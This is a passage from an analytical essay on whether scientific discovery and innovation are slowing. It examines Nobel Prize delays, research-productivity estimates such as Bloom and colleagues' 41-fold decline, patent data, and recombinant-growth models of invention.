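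Carroll's argument has a gap, because he assumes quantum mechanics and so can't rule out a theory that replaces it. But a new theory would have to agree with quantum mechanics wherever engineers already rely on it. New uses would have to come from conditions nobody has tested yet, and Hossenfelder names no such use.

### Waiting longer for a Nobel Prize

Several researchers have tried to measure whether great discoveries are becoming rarer. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) measured the time between the publication of each prizewinning discovery and the award of the prize. A fitted curve, which assumes that this delay grows by a constant percentage each year, gave growth of 1.2 percent a year in physics, which doubles the delay in about 58 years, and 0.8 percent a year in chemistry and in physiology or medicine.

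| Field | Prizes more than 20 years after the discovery, before 1940 → after 1985 | Prizes within 10 years, before 1940 → after 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 11% → 60% | 61% → 15% |
| Chemistry | 15% → 52% | 48% → 18% |
| Physiology or medicine | 24% → 49% | 45% → 9% |

Longer lives, longer training and a growing number of scientists could all lengthen the wait between a discovery and its Nobel Prize. Becattini and colleagues assume that these changes affected every field about equally. They conclude that the extra delay in physics suggests groundbreaking discoveries in fundamental science are becoming less frequent.

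Their own figures partly undercut this. The share of prizes awarded within ten years fell most steeply in medicine, to 9 percent, below the share in physics. More recently, according to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*, which first appeared in 2023, chemistry had the longest average delay over the previous decade, at 30 years, and medicine had the shortest, at 26. This largely removes whatever evidence a longer delay in physics gave that the field was running out of discoveries.

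A long delay could even mean that there are more great discoveries. The astrophysicist Martin Rees told Horgan (2014), in *Science Is Running Out of Things to Discover*, that he saw "a growing backlog of potential winners", although he conceded a possible lull in particle physics. Becattini and colleagues rejected this explanation. If breakthroughs were as common as ever, they argue, discoveries on the scale of relativity would keep turning up too, and a committee would be unlikely to delay recognizing them. This argument is reasonable for the very greatest discoveries, but it is little evidence about the tier below, which includes most useful physics.

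Some of the delay is the time it takes to confirm a theory. Peter Higgs and François Englert predicted the Higgs boson in the 1960s, but the test was so expensive that physicists at CERN did not find the particle until 2012. Higgs and Englert won the Nobel Prize in 2013.

In Scientific American's *It's the End of Fundamental Physics... Again*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar objects to the period chosen for comparison. If the Nobel Prize had begun in 1700, just after Newton's great work, he argues, observers would have waited more than a century for anything as fundamental and might well have concluded that physics was over. The actual prize began in 1901, just before relativity and quantum mechanics, so almost any later period looks poor beside its early decades.

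### Asking the physicists

In *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), the software entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist and computer scientist Michael Nielsen asked scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field was more important. A physicist might have had to choose, for example, between the Compton effect (1927 prize) and giant magnetoresistance (2007 prize). Each decade's score was the probability that respondents would prefer one of its discoveries to one from another decade (Clancy, *Science is getting harder*).

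Scores for physics discoveries peaked in the 1920s and 1930s and then declined, apart from an upturn in the 1960s, according to a survey described in Scientific American's *Facing the End of Science*. Scores for chemistry and medicine stayed roughly flat. Older discoveries have an advantage in such a survey because they have had longer to reach the textbooks and prove their worth. But chemists and medical researchers looked back over the same decades and didn't rate the later ones lower, so hindsight alone probably doesn't explain the decline in physics.

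The survey stops at the end of the 1980s because, Collison and Nielsen explained, only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize, too few to judge the decade. They took the small number as a bad sign in itself. Their count looks too low. By 2018 physicists had won prizes for at least five: a new state of matter called the Bose–Einstein condensate (1995), the accelerating expansion of the universe (1998), evidence that neutrinos have mass (1998), graphene (2004) and gravitational waves (2015). Five is still not many for almost three decades, but it weakens the claim that recent physics has gone unrewarded.

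The survey also asked about importance to science, which can differ a lot from importance to technology. Giant magnetoresistance is a change in a material's electrical resistance in a magnetic field. Few physicists would rank it with quantum mechanics, yet it allowed hard disks to store far more data.

### Huebner's count of innovations

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research center in California, tried in 2005 to measure the rate of innovation directly. He took thousands of important innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, roughly the same as in 1600, and he predicted that it would fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

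Much of this result comes from dividing by world population. There were about 550 million people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so the same rate per person means about four important innovations a year in 1600 and about 45 in 2005. Most of the population growth after 1873 took place in countries where few people could get the education or equipment to invent anything. This growth lowered Huebner's rate without making inventors elsewhere any less productive. His measure is better suited to estimating how much of humanity's talent goes into invention than how productive inventors are.

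The futurist Ray Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary, because its compilers decided what was important and the transistor counts once, like any minor entry. Recent inventions had also had little time to prove themselves. John Smart, another futurist, argued that much innovation now takes place inside machines, where people barely notice it.

Huebner's count of American patents per person shows a similar peak in 1915. But Kelly and colleagues, whose patent study found three waves of breakthroughs, report that patents per person have risen steeply since 1980. Huebner's count is weaker evidence of a slowdown than the productivity figures.

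### The ceiling on heat engines

Known laws can also limit technology directly, by setting a maximum that no design can exceed. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out such a limit for engines that turn heat into motion, which include steam engines, car engines and most power stations:

highest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

In a modern gas-fired power station, the gas burns at about 1,600°C, which is 1,873 kelvins above absolute zero, and the surroundings are at about 300 kelvins. The limit on efficiency is 1 − 300 ÷ 1,873, or 84 percent. The best plants turn about 64 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity.

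Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 had an efficiency of about half a percent, and the figure has risen more than a hundredfold since. At today's temperatures, engineers can raise it further by at most a factor of 1.3. Hotter engines would raise the limit, but only to 91 percent at 3,000°C, which would melt the metal in today's turbines. Carnot's law therefore rules out doubling the efficiency of the best plants.

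This is the clearest case of the "only once" argument, and it's firmer than most of Gordon's ceilings. But it limits only the electricity obtained from each unit of fuel. Carnot's law doesn't limit how cheaply a power station can be built, and one that cost half as much to build would also make power cheaper. Solar panels don't burn fuel, though they have their own efficiency limit. Carnot published his limit more than half a century before the great inventions, when engines were still far below it. Physical limits slow down technologies that are close to them, and different technologies reach their limits at different times.

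### From physics to technology

An end to great discoveries in physics would slow innovation only if innovation depended on new ones, and much of it never has. Running water and indoor plumbing, which Gordon ranks among the great inventions, required pipes, pumps and sewers but no new law of physics. Other inventions did depend on fundamental discoveries, but often came long after them.

Physicists worked out quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926, and researchers at Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947. During those 22 years, others used the theory to explain why some materials conduct electricity only partly, and chemists and engineers learned to make the very pure germanium that the first transistor needed. The large gains in American productivity from computers came between 1994 and 2004, about seventy years after the theory. Nuclear physics led to applications much faster. Chemists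 in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in 1938, and the first reactor ran in 1942.

These delays make it hard to blame physics for the slowdown in productivity growth around 1970. Hossenfelder dates the stagnation in the foundations of physics to the mid-1970s at the earliest, which is too late to have caused the slowdown. Carroll's date of 1947 for the last useful discovery fits better if the effect took about as long as the transistor did. If it took seventy years, as the computer boom did, it would have started only around 2017. Neither delay is obviously the right one, so the timing neither confirms nor refutes the argument.

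Hossenfelder attributes today's progress outside the foundations of physics largely to computing power and miniaturization, both of which rest on discoveries from the early twentieth century. Without new discoveries, she expects this progress to stagnate too. She doesn't say when, and judging by the record so far, old discoveries can remain useful for a very long time.

In 2012, for example, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier turned a bacterial defense system into a gene-editing tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, which won them the Nobel Prize in 2020. The tool relies entirely on chemistry whose underlying laws were already known in the 1920s. Quantum computers involve new ideas, but they too use physical laws that Carroll dates to well over half a century ago. Dijkgraaf points out that only a small sample of the possible molecules and materials exist in nature. Inventors can search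 for the rest without new physics, though the search may be expensive.

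## The rising cost of new ideas, and of turning them into growth

If inventors have to search harder for each improvement, the extra cost should show up in figures on research. Economists look for it in research productivity, the growth obtained per unit of research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made the best-known estimates, and the *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2020. They start from one equation:

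economic growth = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If an industry once needed 1,000 researchers to grow 2 percent a year and now needs 4,000, its research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old level, even though its growth rate hasn't changed.

Many models of growth rule out such a fall. In economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, a constant number of researchers keeps the economy growing at a constant rate forever, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Americans now do far more research than they did in 1990, but growth hasn't sped up to match.

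### The 41-fold fall

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort in "effective researchers" rather than by headcount. They divide the national accounts' figure for investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development, by the average yearly earnings of men with at least four years of college. If a country spends $10 billion and these men earn $100,000 on average, it has 100,000 effective researchers. This method converts spending on laboratory equipment into the number of people the money could have hired. It also gives less weight to less able researchers, provided they earn less.

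For results, they use average TFP growth in each decade. Between the 1930s and 2000–14, the effective number of American researchers rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year. TFP growth fell by a factor of about 1.8, so:

fall in research productivity = 23 × 1.8 ≈ 41

Most of the fall in research productivity reflects the expansion of research. If TFP growth had held steady since the 1930s, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold.

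Some of the added researchers probably duplicate one another's work, so the number of useful researchers would grow more slowly than the total. Bloom and colleagues reply that research productivity still clearly declines even if the growth rate of research effort is halved, an adjustment they call extreme. Halving it would reduce the 23-fold rise in effort to roughly fivefold, and the 41-fold fall in productivity to eight- or ninefold.

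The early data are a bigger worry. The intellectual property figure includes software, music, books and movies, and research spending before the Second World War is poorly recorded. If more inventors worked outside formal laboratories in the 1930s, research has grown less since then than it appears to have. The eightfold fall that Bloom and colleagues find between the 1960s and the 2000s is therefore more reliable than the 41-fold one.

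### Eighteen times the researchers for the same chip

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is a growth rate of 35 percent a year with continuous compounding, and Bloom and colleagues treat it as constant from 1971 to 2014. They then added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment around the world, and divided it by the graduate wage. Research effort had risen 18-fold. If effort in 1971 counts as 1, then:

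research productivity in 1971 = 35 ÷ 1 = 35

research productivity in 2014 = 35 ÷ 18 ≈ 1.9

This is a decline of 6.8 percent a year. The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. A narrow definition, which weights each company's spending by the share of its patents in semiconductors, gives an eightfold fall, and a broad one gives a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but that mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since it did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

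Bloom and colleagues found similar declines elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year in work on seed yields, and at a similar rate in work to reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85 percent of the publicly traded companies they examined, by about 10 percent a year on average. Gordon also cites diminishing returns to research on new drugs, though regulation may be partly responsible.

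### Why steady growth needs ever more researchers

Charles Jones, one of the four authors, has a model that explains how growth can stay steady while research productivity falls. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, begins with a property of ideas that Romer emphasized. A million office workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, which depends on how many people are looking for them:

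growth rate of ideas = (number of researchers)^λ ÷ (stock of ideas)^β

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work and equals 1 if there is none. The exponent β measures how quickly further percentage gains become harder. Romer's model in effect sets β to zero. With λ at 1, American data imply a β of about 3, so each time the stock of ideas doubles, the economy needs about eight times (2³) as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

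Chips, the best-known example of falling research productivity, have a β of only about 0.2, compared with 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Relative to the progress made, chips were one of the easier fields in which to keep finding ideas. Transistor counts doubled about 22 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling needed only about 14 percent more researchers than the last. Research productivity fell quickly because the industry advanced so quickly.

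For growth to stay steady in the model, the number of researchers has to keep rising. Researchers can become a larger share of the population for a long time, but not forever, so in the end their number can grow only as fast as the population. Jones estimates that:

long-run growth of income per person ≈ ⅓ × population growth

Population growth of 1 percent a year would then support income growth of only about 0.3 percent. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950, and Jones attributes the difference to changes that can't go on indefinitely.

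| Source of growth since the 1950s | Points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More people doing research | 0.7 | Their share of the workforce can't pass 100 percent |
| More schooling | 0.5 | Young people's schooling has leveled off since the 1990s |
| Better use of people and capital, partly through less discrimination in hiring | 0.3 | Nothing is left to gain once both are in their best use |
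| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share can't pass 100 percent |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Lasts only as long as the population grows |

Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He assumed the one-third rule and attributed whatever it left unexplained to more people doing research, so the split between that row and population growth is uncertain. The pessimistic conclusion is more reliable, because every source of growth above the last row has a limit.

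The limits may still be far away. Ideas cross borders, so the relevant population includes every country that produces them. Jones points out that China, India and the many women who have not had the chance to invent could supply talented researchers for decades. Machines might also take over some of the researchers' work.

### When the population stops growing

A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman. In the United Nations figures that Jones (2022) used in *The End of Economic Growth?*, the average was 1.8 in the United States and 1.7 in China. Jones works out what his model implies if such rates persist.

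With a constant population, people keep finding ideas and living standards rise without limit, but ever more slowly. Suppose income per person is growing at 1 percent a year when the population stops growing, and β is 3. The model's equation implies that income would be 59 percent higher after a century and 91 percent higher after two. If growth had stayed at 1 percent, income would have risen by about 170 percent in the first century.

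A shrinking population has a worse effect, because the flow of new ideas dries up. If the population falls by 1 percent a year from the same starting point, income per person approaches a fixed level:

final income ÷ present income = (1 + 3)^⅓ ≈ 1.59

Allowing for duplicated research raises the plateau to around 90 percent above present income. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. A population decline of 1 percent a year is near the top of the range he considers realistic, and a slower decline would give a higher plateau. Income also plateaus in Romer's model, at 170 percent above its present level, so the two models' predictions differ less for a shrinking population than for a stable one.

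The model describes a future problem better than it explains the past. Growth slowed around 1970 while the number of researchers was rising fast. The equation can account for this only if the difficulty of finding ideas was rising even faster, and Jones's β doesn't explain why that would have happened.

### Why each researcher might find less

Benjamin Jones, a different economist, argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that new ideas get harder to produce as knowledge grows, because each generation of inventors must learn more before it can add anything. Using patent records and the ages of 55,000 inventors, he found that inventors in a wide range of technologies were getting older before their first patent, specializing more narrowly and working in larger teams.

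Longer training leaves people fewer years for inventing, and narrower knowledge means that a problem one person might once have solved now takes several specialists working together.

As a rough calculation, an inventor who starts at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 60 loses a seventh of a career. If teams also became three times as large without producing more inventions each, inventions per person would fall about 3.5-fold. Even with these generous assumptions, that is less than the eightfold decline since the 1960s, and far less than the 41-fold one. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that Benjamin Jones's evidence doesn't connect inventors' ages and team sizes to the growth of the whole economy.

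Fort and colleagues also describe a 2024 model by Ekerdt and Wu, in which the people best suited to research take it up first. As the profession expands, it draws in people who are relatively better at other work, and the average researcher's output falls. In the model, this decline ends when the profession stops taking a larger share of the workforce. Bloom and colleagues think their method already accounts for weaker recruits, because they should earn less and so count for less. But pay may track research ability poorly, especially in universities, where a brilliant chemist can earn much the same as an average one.

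Institutions may be partly responsible too. Sobkowicz cites an experiment in which grant reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower marks. He also describes research suggesting that papers in very large fields keep citing established works, which makes it hard for new ideas to get noticed. If these problems explain much of the decline, better funding rules could reverse part of it, but the burden of knowledge would be much harder to reduce.

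### Patents per research dollar

Research has to produce ideas, and those ideas then have to raise output. In their figures for the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues compare research directly with growth, without measuring the ideas in between. Fort and colleagues tried to measure them by counting patents, linking American patents to Census Bureau records that cover nearly every private employer in the country from 1977 onward.

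Their data show the familiar puzzle, in which research spending rose threefold after inflation while growth in sales per worker changed little. But patents per research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their 1977–81 level by 2012–16. Counts limited to influential patents were also higher at the end of the period than at the start. A 10 percent increase in a company's research spending was followed by 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6 percent more in the 2010s.

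Fort and colleagues think earlier studies found patents per research dollar falling because they often relied on publicly traded companies. Among those companies, the measure did end slightly below its starting point, but their share of patents fell from 63 to 55 percent. Manufacturers' share fell from over 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s. This counts against the part of Bloom and colleagues' evidence that comes from public companies, but not against their work on chips or crops.

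Patents also remained as closely tied to growth as before. If a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17.

Companies' growth from factors other than new patents weakened. Between 2007 and 2017, the total sales of patenting companies didn't grow after inflation. Their new patents predicted a gain of about 4 percent, but other factors offset it, and changes in employment had almost no net effect. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, published in the magazine Asterisk, similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

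Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, however, because companies also use them to keep rivals out. Argente, Baslandze and colleagues (2025) found in *Patents to Products* that the link between patents and new products weakens as companies get larger. If large companies now file more patents to block competitors, patents per research dollar could rise with no increase in invention. Fort and colleagues reply that a surge in weak patents should have weakened the link between patents and growth, which didn't happen. Their reply is partly convincing, but companies that are growing anyway may also file more patents, and the study can't fully separate growth that leads to patents from growth that results from them.

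The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. Fort and colleagues count individual patents. By their count, a laboratory that produces ten patents every year has constant output, but its stock of patents grows by a smaller percentage each year. Both papers could be right if an ordinary new idea adds a fixed amount to existing knowledge.

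### Percentages or fixed amounts

Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, proposed in *Additive Growth* (2022) that TFP rises by a roughly fixed amount each year. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) tests the idea at length. If American TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That amounted to growth of 2.5 percent at the start, 1.25 percent after 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and 1 percent after 60 years.

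On this view, the percentage growth rate should fall over time. Callum Jones and colleagues fitted an exponential curve and a straight line to TFP for 1947–83 and projected both to 2019. The exponential curve ended far above actual TFP, while the straight line stayed close to it. The straight line also did better in most of 23 countries. In ten-year forecasts, the exponential model's errors were 30 to 60 percent larger than the straight line's.

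Philippon finds that the size of the fixed yearly addition changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, and since the late 1990s TFP growth in the euro area has slowed even by his measure. Neither model could have predicted the jump around 1930, which matters more to American living standards than anything since. The additive model describes growth between such jumps well but doesn't explain the jumps. It also misses shorter swings such as the pickup of 1994–2004, because a constant yearly addition can't produce a dip followed by a recovery.

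A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* made a related objection about chips. After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as it was at the start, so the next doubling adds over 30 million times as many transistors as the first did. Chip researchers have become far more productive if productivity is measured by transistors added, but 18 times less productive if it is measured by percentage growth.

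Measuring productivity growth in percentages makes sense if the question is whether growth can continue at its old rate. Measuring it in fixed amounts is fairer to researchers, because constant percentage growth requires each generation to take a bigger step than the last. But even fixed gains can require more researchers over time. If total factor productivity rises by the same amount each year but this takes 23 times as many researchers, each of them adds one twenty-third as much as before.

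The two groups of economists disagree about whether even fixed additions are becoming harder to find. Charles Jones's β of 3 implies that they are. Callum Jones and colleagues infer that fixed additions are about as easy to find as ever, which fits the data only if most added researchers duplicate one another's work or if official figures greatly exaggerate the growth of research. They think those figures are poor because formal research spending captures only part of what innovators do. That criticism is fair for the 1930s, but it seems less likely to explain the whole measured increase in research since the 1960s.

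### When TFP is the wrong yardstick

Other critics doubt that TFP can measure ideas at all. Charles Jones himself observes that TFP fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, although neither country can have lost its technical knowledge. He suspects that capital and workers were increasingly stuck in the wrong companies. If TFP can fall without any loss of ideas, it can also grow slowly for reasons unrelated to research, such as changes in regulation or competition. According to Callum Jones and colleagues, Alexey Guzey and his coauthors argued in 2021 that the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find depends on the choice of productivity measure.

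Bloom and colleagues answer with their case studies, which use direct counts, such as transistors or bushels of corn, instead of TFP. But a case study follows one technology as it matures, so it would miss a country that kept growing by moving on to new ones. In medicine, for instance, chemists have partly made up for finding fewer new molecular building blocks by combining known ones into new drugs. To rule out this possibility, Bloom and colleagues return to the figures for the whole economy, which use TFP. Each kind of evidence avoids the other's weakness, so a skeptic could still be right, but only if both were wrong in the same direction for separate reasons.

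### Slower spread from leading firms

A company that invents a better way to run a warehouse raises its own productivity, but most of the benefit to the economy comes when other companies copy the method. If copying has slowed, growth would be lower even if research were as productive as ever.

Égert (2026), in *Spinning Jennies and Silicon*, attributes the productivity slowdown in rich countries since the mid-2000s partly to the slower spread of leading technologies and weaker competition from new firms. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates similarly argued in 2023, according to a summary by Callum Jones and colleagues, that growing barriers to the spread of knowledge between firms can explain changes in how many American businesses open and close and in how income is divided.

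Patents may be one barrier to turning new ideas into growth. Argente and colleagues found that market leaders' patents bring in more revenue than the leaders' own new products can explain, and are associated with less innovation by competitors. Fort and colleagues report that companies with more than 10,000 workers held about 70 percent of breakthrough patents in the 1970s, 59 percent in the 1990s and about 70 percent again in the 2010s. The share recovered at about the time growth from "other factors" turned negative, and they suggest that large companies may have become better at keeping ideas to themselves.

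Slower population growth could add to the problem. Charles Jones cites a 2021 model by Michael Peters and Conor Walsh in which slower population growth leads to fewer new firms, more concentrated industries and lower productivity growth. If the model is right, an aging country has fewer new firms to challenge the old ones, as well as fewer people looking for ideas.

This evidence is mostly indirect. Fort and colleagues use the part of growth that their data don't explain to infer that ideas are spreading less between companies, without observing one company copying another. That unexplained part also includes the effects of the 2008 financial crisis. The link between leaders' patents and rivals' innovation could also arise because strong companies tend to have weak rivals.

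Slower copying would also have a limited effect. Suppose leading firms improve by 2 percent a year, and the time other firms take to catch up grows from five years to ten. The other firms end up about 10 percent less productive than they would have been. If this happened over 15 years, their growth would be about 0.7 points a year lower during that time, then return to 2 percent. An effect of that size could account for a good part of the slowdown after 2004. The slowdown around 1970 needs another explanation, because the growth that Fort and colleagues attribute to factors other than patents was still rising until the early 1990s.

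## Invention as the combination of existing technologies

Many economists think inventors can hardly run out of ideas, even if each one takes more research than the last, because inventors make new technologies by combining existing ones, a process called recombination. Each invention can be used in later ones, so the number of possible inventions grows with the number already made.

Radio was developed by combining existing technologies. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) describes how engineers built the amplifier in 1912 from a vacuum tube and other existing circuit parts. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which produces a pure wave, and the two together made possible the mixer, which shifts a signal from one frequency to another. With these parts, engineers could build radio transmitters and receivers.

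W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, is the best-known advocate of the view that inventions combine existing technologies. In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) says new technology has one other source, newly discovered phenomena that people occasionally turn into building blocks, as the builders of the first reactor did with nuclear fission.

In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee dispute Gordon's view that a country uses up the gains from the great inventions. They argue that inventions are building blocks that people can keep recombining. One of their examples is PCR, a method of copying DNA. Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for it, nearly dismissed the idea as too easy because "every step involved had been done already".

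The view that inventions are combinations of existing technologies is almost impossible to refute when stated this broadly. *Scientific Creativity* cites an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions that found every one of them to be a combination, and the paper's own examples include special relativity. If relativity counts, it is hard to think of a discovery or invention that wouldn't. Learning anything about stagnation from this view requires estimating how fast the number of possible combinations grows and how many of them are useful.

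### Counting the possibilities

The simplest combination is a pair. Each of *n* technologies can pair with *n* − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so:

number of pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Ten technologies can form 45 pairs, 20 can form 190, and 100 can form 4,950. Doubling the number of technologies from 10 to 20 therefore more than quadruples the number of possible pairs.

The number of possible combinations grows far faster if inventors can combine any number of technologies at once. Each technology is then either in the combination or out of it, so n technologies give 2ⁿ combinations. Ten technologies give 1,024 and 20 give about a million. With 266, there are about as many combinations as atoms in the observable universe, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of invention.

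### Weitzman's model

The economist Martin Weitzman turned this arithmetic into a theory of growth. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman 1998) compares research to plant breeding, in which an agricultural station crosses existing varieties to get better ones. It also gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of filament materials for his light bulb before one worked.

In the model, researchers start each period with the pairs that the latest ideas have made possible and nobody has tried. They spend money on testing them, and the chance that a pair works rises with the money spent on it. Successful pairs join the stock of ideas, where they form new pairs for the next period. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write this as:

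new ideas = untried pairs × chance of success at the amount spent per pair

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1 percent of pairs work. Working it forward, and rounding the successes down each time, gives these figures:

| Round | Ideas at the start | Untried pairs | New ideas | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
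| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 40% |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 51% |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 89% |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 214% |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 | 840% |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 | 8,696% |

In exponential growth the last column would stay the same. Here it rises because each new idea can pair with every existing one, and the stock of ideas keeps growing. When there are 200 ideas, a new one creates about 200 untried pairs, which lead to about two further ideas. When there are 2,000, a new one leads to about 20. The possibilities therefore eventually outgrow any exponential.

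By the same arithmetic, growth stalls if the stock of ideas is too small. With 50 ideas, a new one creates only about 50 pairs, which yield half an idea on average. Each round adds less than the last, and the process stops before the stock reaches 100. Some economists have used this kind of pattern to explain why living standards hardly changed for centuries and then took off. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a 2019 model by Roger Koppl, Abigail Devereaux and others in which random tinkering makes an industrial revolution inevitable somewhere. The model produces a curve with the right shape, but so do many others, and it can't explain why the takeoff began in Britain.

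Weitzman explained that income in rich countries has not exploded in this way because research budgets limit how many pairs can be tested. Suppose each test costs $1 million. The American economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020, so Americans could have tested every pair in round 6 for less than a tenth of their output. Testing every pair in round 7 would cost about $153 trillion, seven times that year's output. From then on, a research budget of $1 trillion would pay for a million tests and yield 10,000 new ideas, whether 2 million or 2 billion pairs were waiting.

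Growth then settles at a constant percentage rate, because new ideas raise output, higher output pays for more testing, and more testing yields proportionally more ideas. Weitzman concluded that the final limit on growth is the ability "to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

Brynjolfsson and McAfee hoped that the internet would loosen this limit. They admired Quirky, which asked the public to suggest products and vote on which ones to make. Quirky had raised more than $90 million by 2012 but filed for bankruptcy in 2015. It did not fail for lack of ideas, though one failure proves little.

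Plentiful ideas don't guarantee growth even in theory. Tsur and Zemel extended Weitzman's model so that society chooses how much to spend on research. In their model, research may not be worth its cost to a country that starts with too little capital, and the country then stagnates no matter how many untried pairs of ideas it has.

Steady growth in Weitzman's model also depends on the chance of success staying the same, and the American record suggests that it hasn't. In the model, a country that puts a larger share of its output into research grows faster. A larger share of Americans do research than in the 1950s, but growth is slower. Weitzman also found that growth could stop altogether if combining ideas became harder.

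### Good and bad recipes

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) tells a story about an early seminar where Paul Romer showed how many combinations are possible. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream". Charles Jones, whose model ties long-run growth to population, asks in this paper how good the best combination is likely to be.

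He starts with a 1997 model by the economist Samuel Kortum, in which each piece of research is a draw from a distribution of good and bad ideas, and people use only the best idea found so far. A light bulb, for example, is valuable because it is better than a candle, and having two sources of light matters much less. Progress therefore depends on how quickly the best of *K* draws improves as *K* grows.

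After *K* draws, the chance that the next one sets a new record is about 1 in *K*. Similarly, if temperatures are random and the climate is stable, then after 1,000 days of measurements the chance that tomorrow is the hottest day yet is about 1 in 1,000. Charles Jones shows that the 1 in *K* chance holds for almost any distribution. The distribution determines how much better the new record is.

Kortum assumed a Pareto distribution, in which very good ideas are rare but not extremely rare. The chance that a draw beats a value *x* is *x*^−α, where a larger α makes good ideas rarer. Setting that chance equal to 1/*K* gives the typical best draw:

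best of *K* draws ≈ *K*^(1/α)

If α is 2, researchers must make four times as many draws to double the best result. Growth stays steady as long as the number of draws grows by a constant percentage. This fits the fact that rich countries have needed ever more researchers.

Most familiar distributions have thinner tails, meaning that extreme values are much rarer. In an exponential distribution, the chance that a draw beats *x* is *e*^−x, with *x* measured in suitable units. Setting this equal to 1/*K* gives:

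best of *K* draws ≈ ln *K*

Suppose each draw is a recipe, and researchers can include or leave out each of 20 ingredients. They have 2²⁰ possible recipes, or about a million, and the best one scores about 13.9. With 40 ingredients they have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, and the best one scores about 27.7. Having about a million times as many recipes only doubles the best score.

Growth from new combinations would be very slow if researchers had to test recipes one by one. Bloom and colleagues estimated that American research effort has grown by 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s. At that rate, going from a million tested recipes to a trillion would take about 320 years and would only double the best result.

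Charles Jones assumes instead that researchers work through ingredients and learn about all the new recipes each one makes possible. Good recipes are rare, but the number of recipes grows fast enough to offset this exactly, so the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. If ingredients increase by 2 percent a year, productivity does too. But working through ingredients takes researchers, so long-run growth in this model again depends on population growth.

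The result changes with the distribution:

| Distribution of recipes | Best recipe with *N* ingredients grows like | Productivity if ingredients grow 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | *N* | Grows 2% a year |
| Normal (the bell curve) | √*N* | Grows 1% a year |
| Gompertz (used to model human lifespans) | ln *N* | Rises by a fixed amount each year, so percentage growth shrinks |
| Lognormal | *e*^√*N* | Grows faster and faster |

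Nobody has observed the distribution of all possible inventions, so economists can't directly tell which row is right. The Gompertz row matches Thomas Philippon's finding that TFP has risen by a roughly fixed amount each year. The model is useful for thinking about growth, but the same explosion of possibilities can lead to steady, slowing or explosive growth, so it isn't enough by itself to predict the pace of progress.

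### Who sorts the recipes

Adding a forty-first ingredient creates another 1.1 trillion recipes, too many for any laboratory to test. Charles Jones replies that researchers can reject most bad recipes at a glance. Chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining billions of lines of play, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never entered his mind. Jones adds that research teams have grown, perhaps because judging the best recipes now takes more people.

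These replies work for chicken ice cream but less well for Edison's filaments, since he couldn't tell which material would glow for hours without trying it. If testing each recipe costs real money, as in Weitzman's model, but good recipes are as rare as in Jones's, growth slows. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* makes this point and suggests that people's ability to sort recipes will probably run out eventually.

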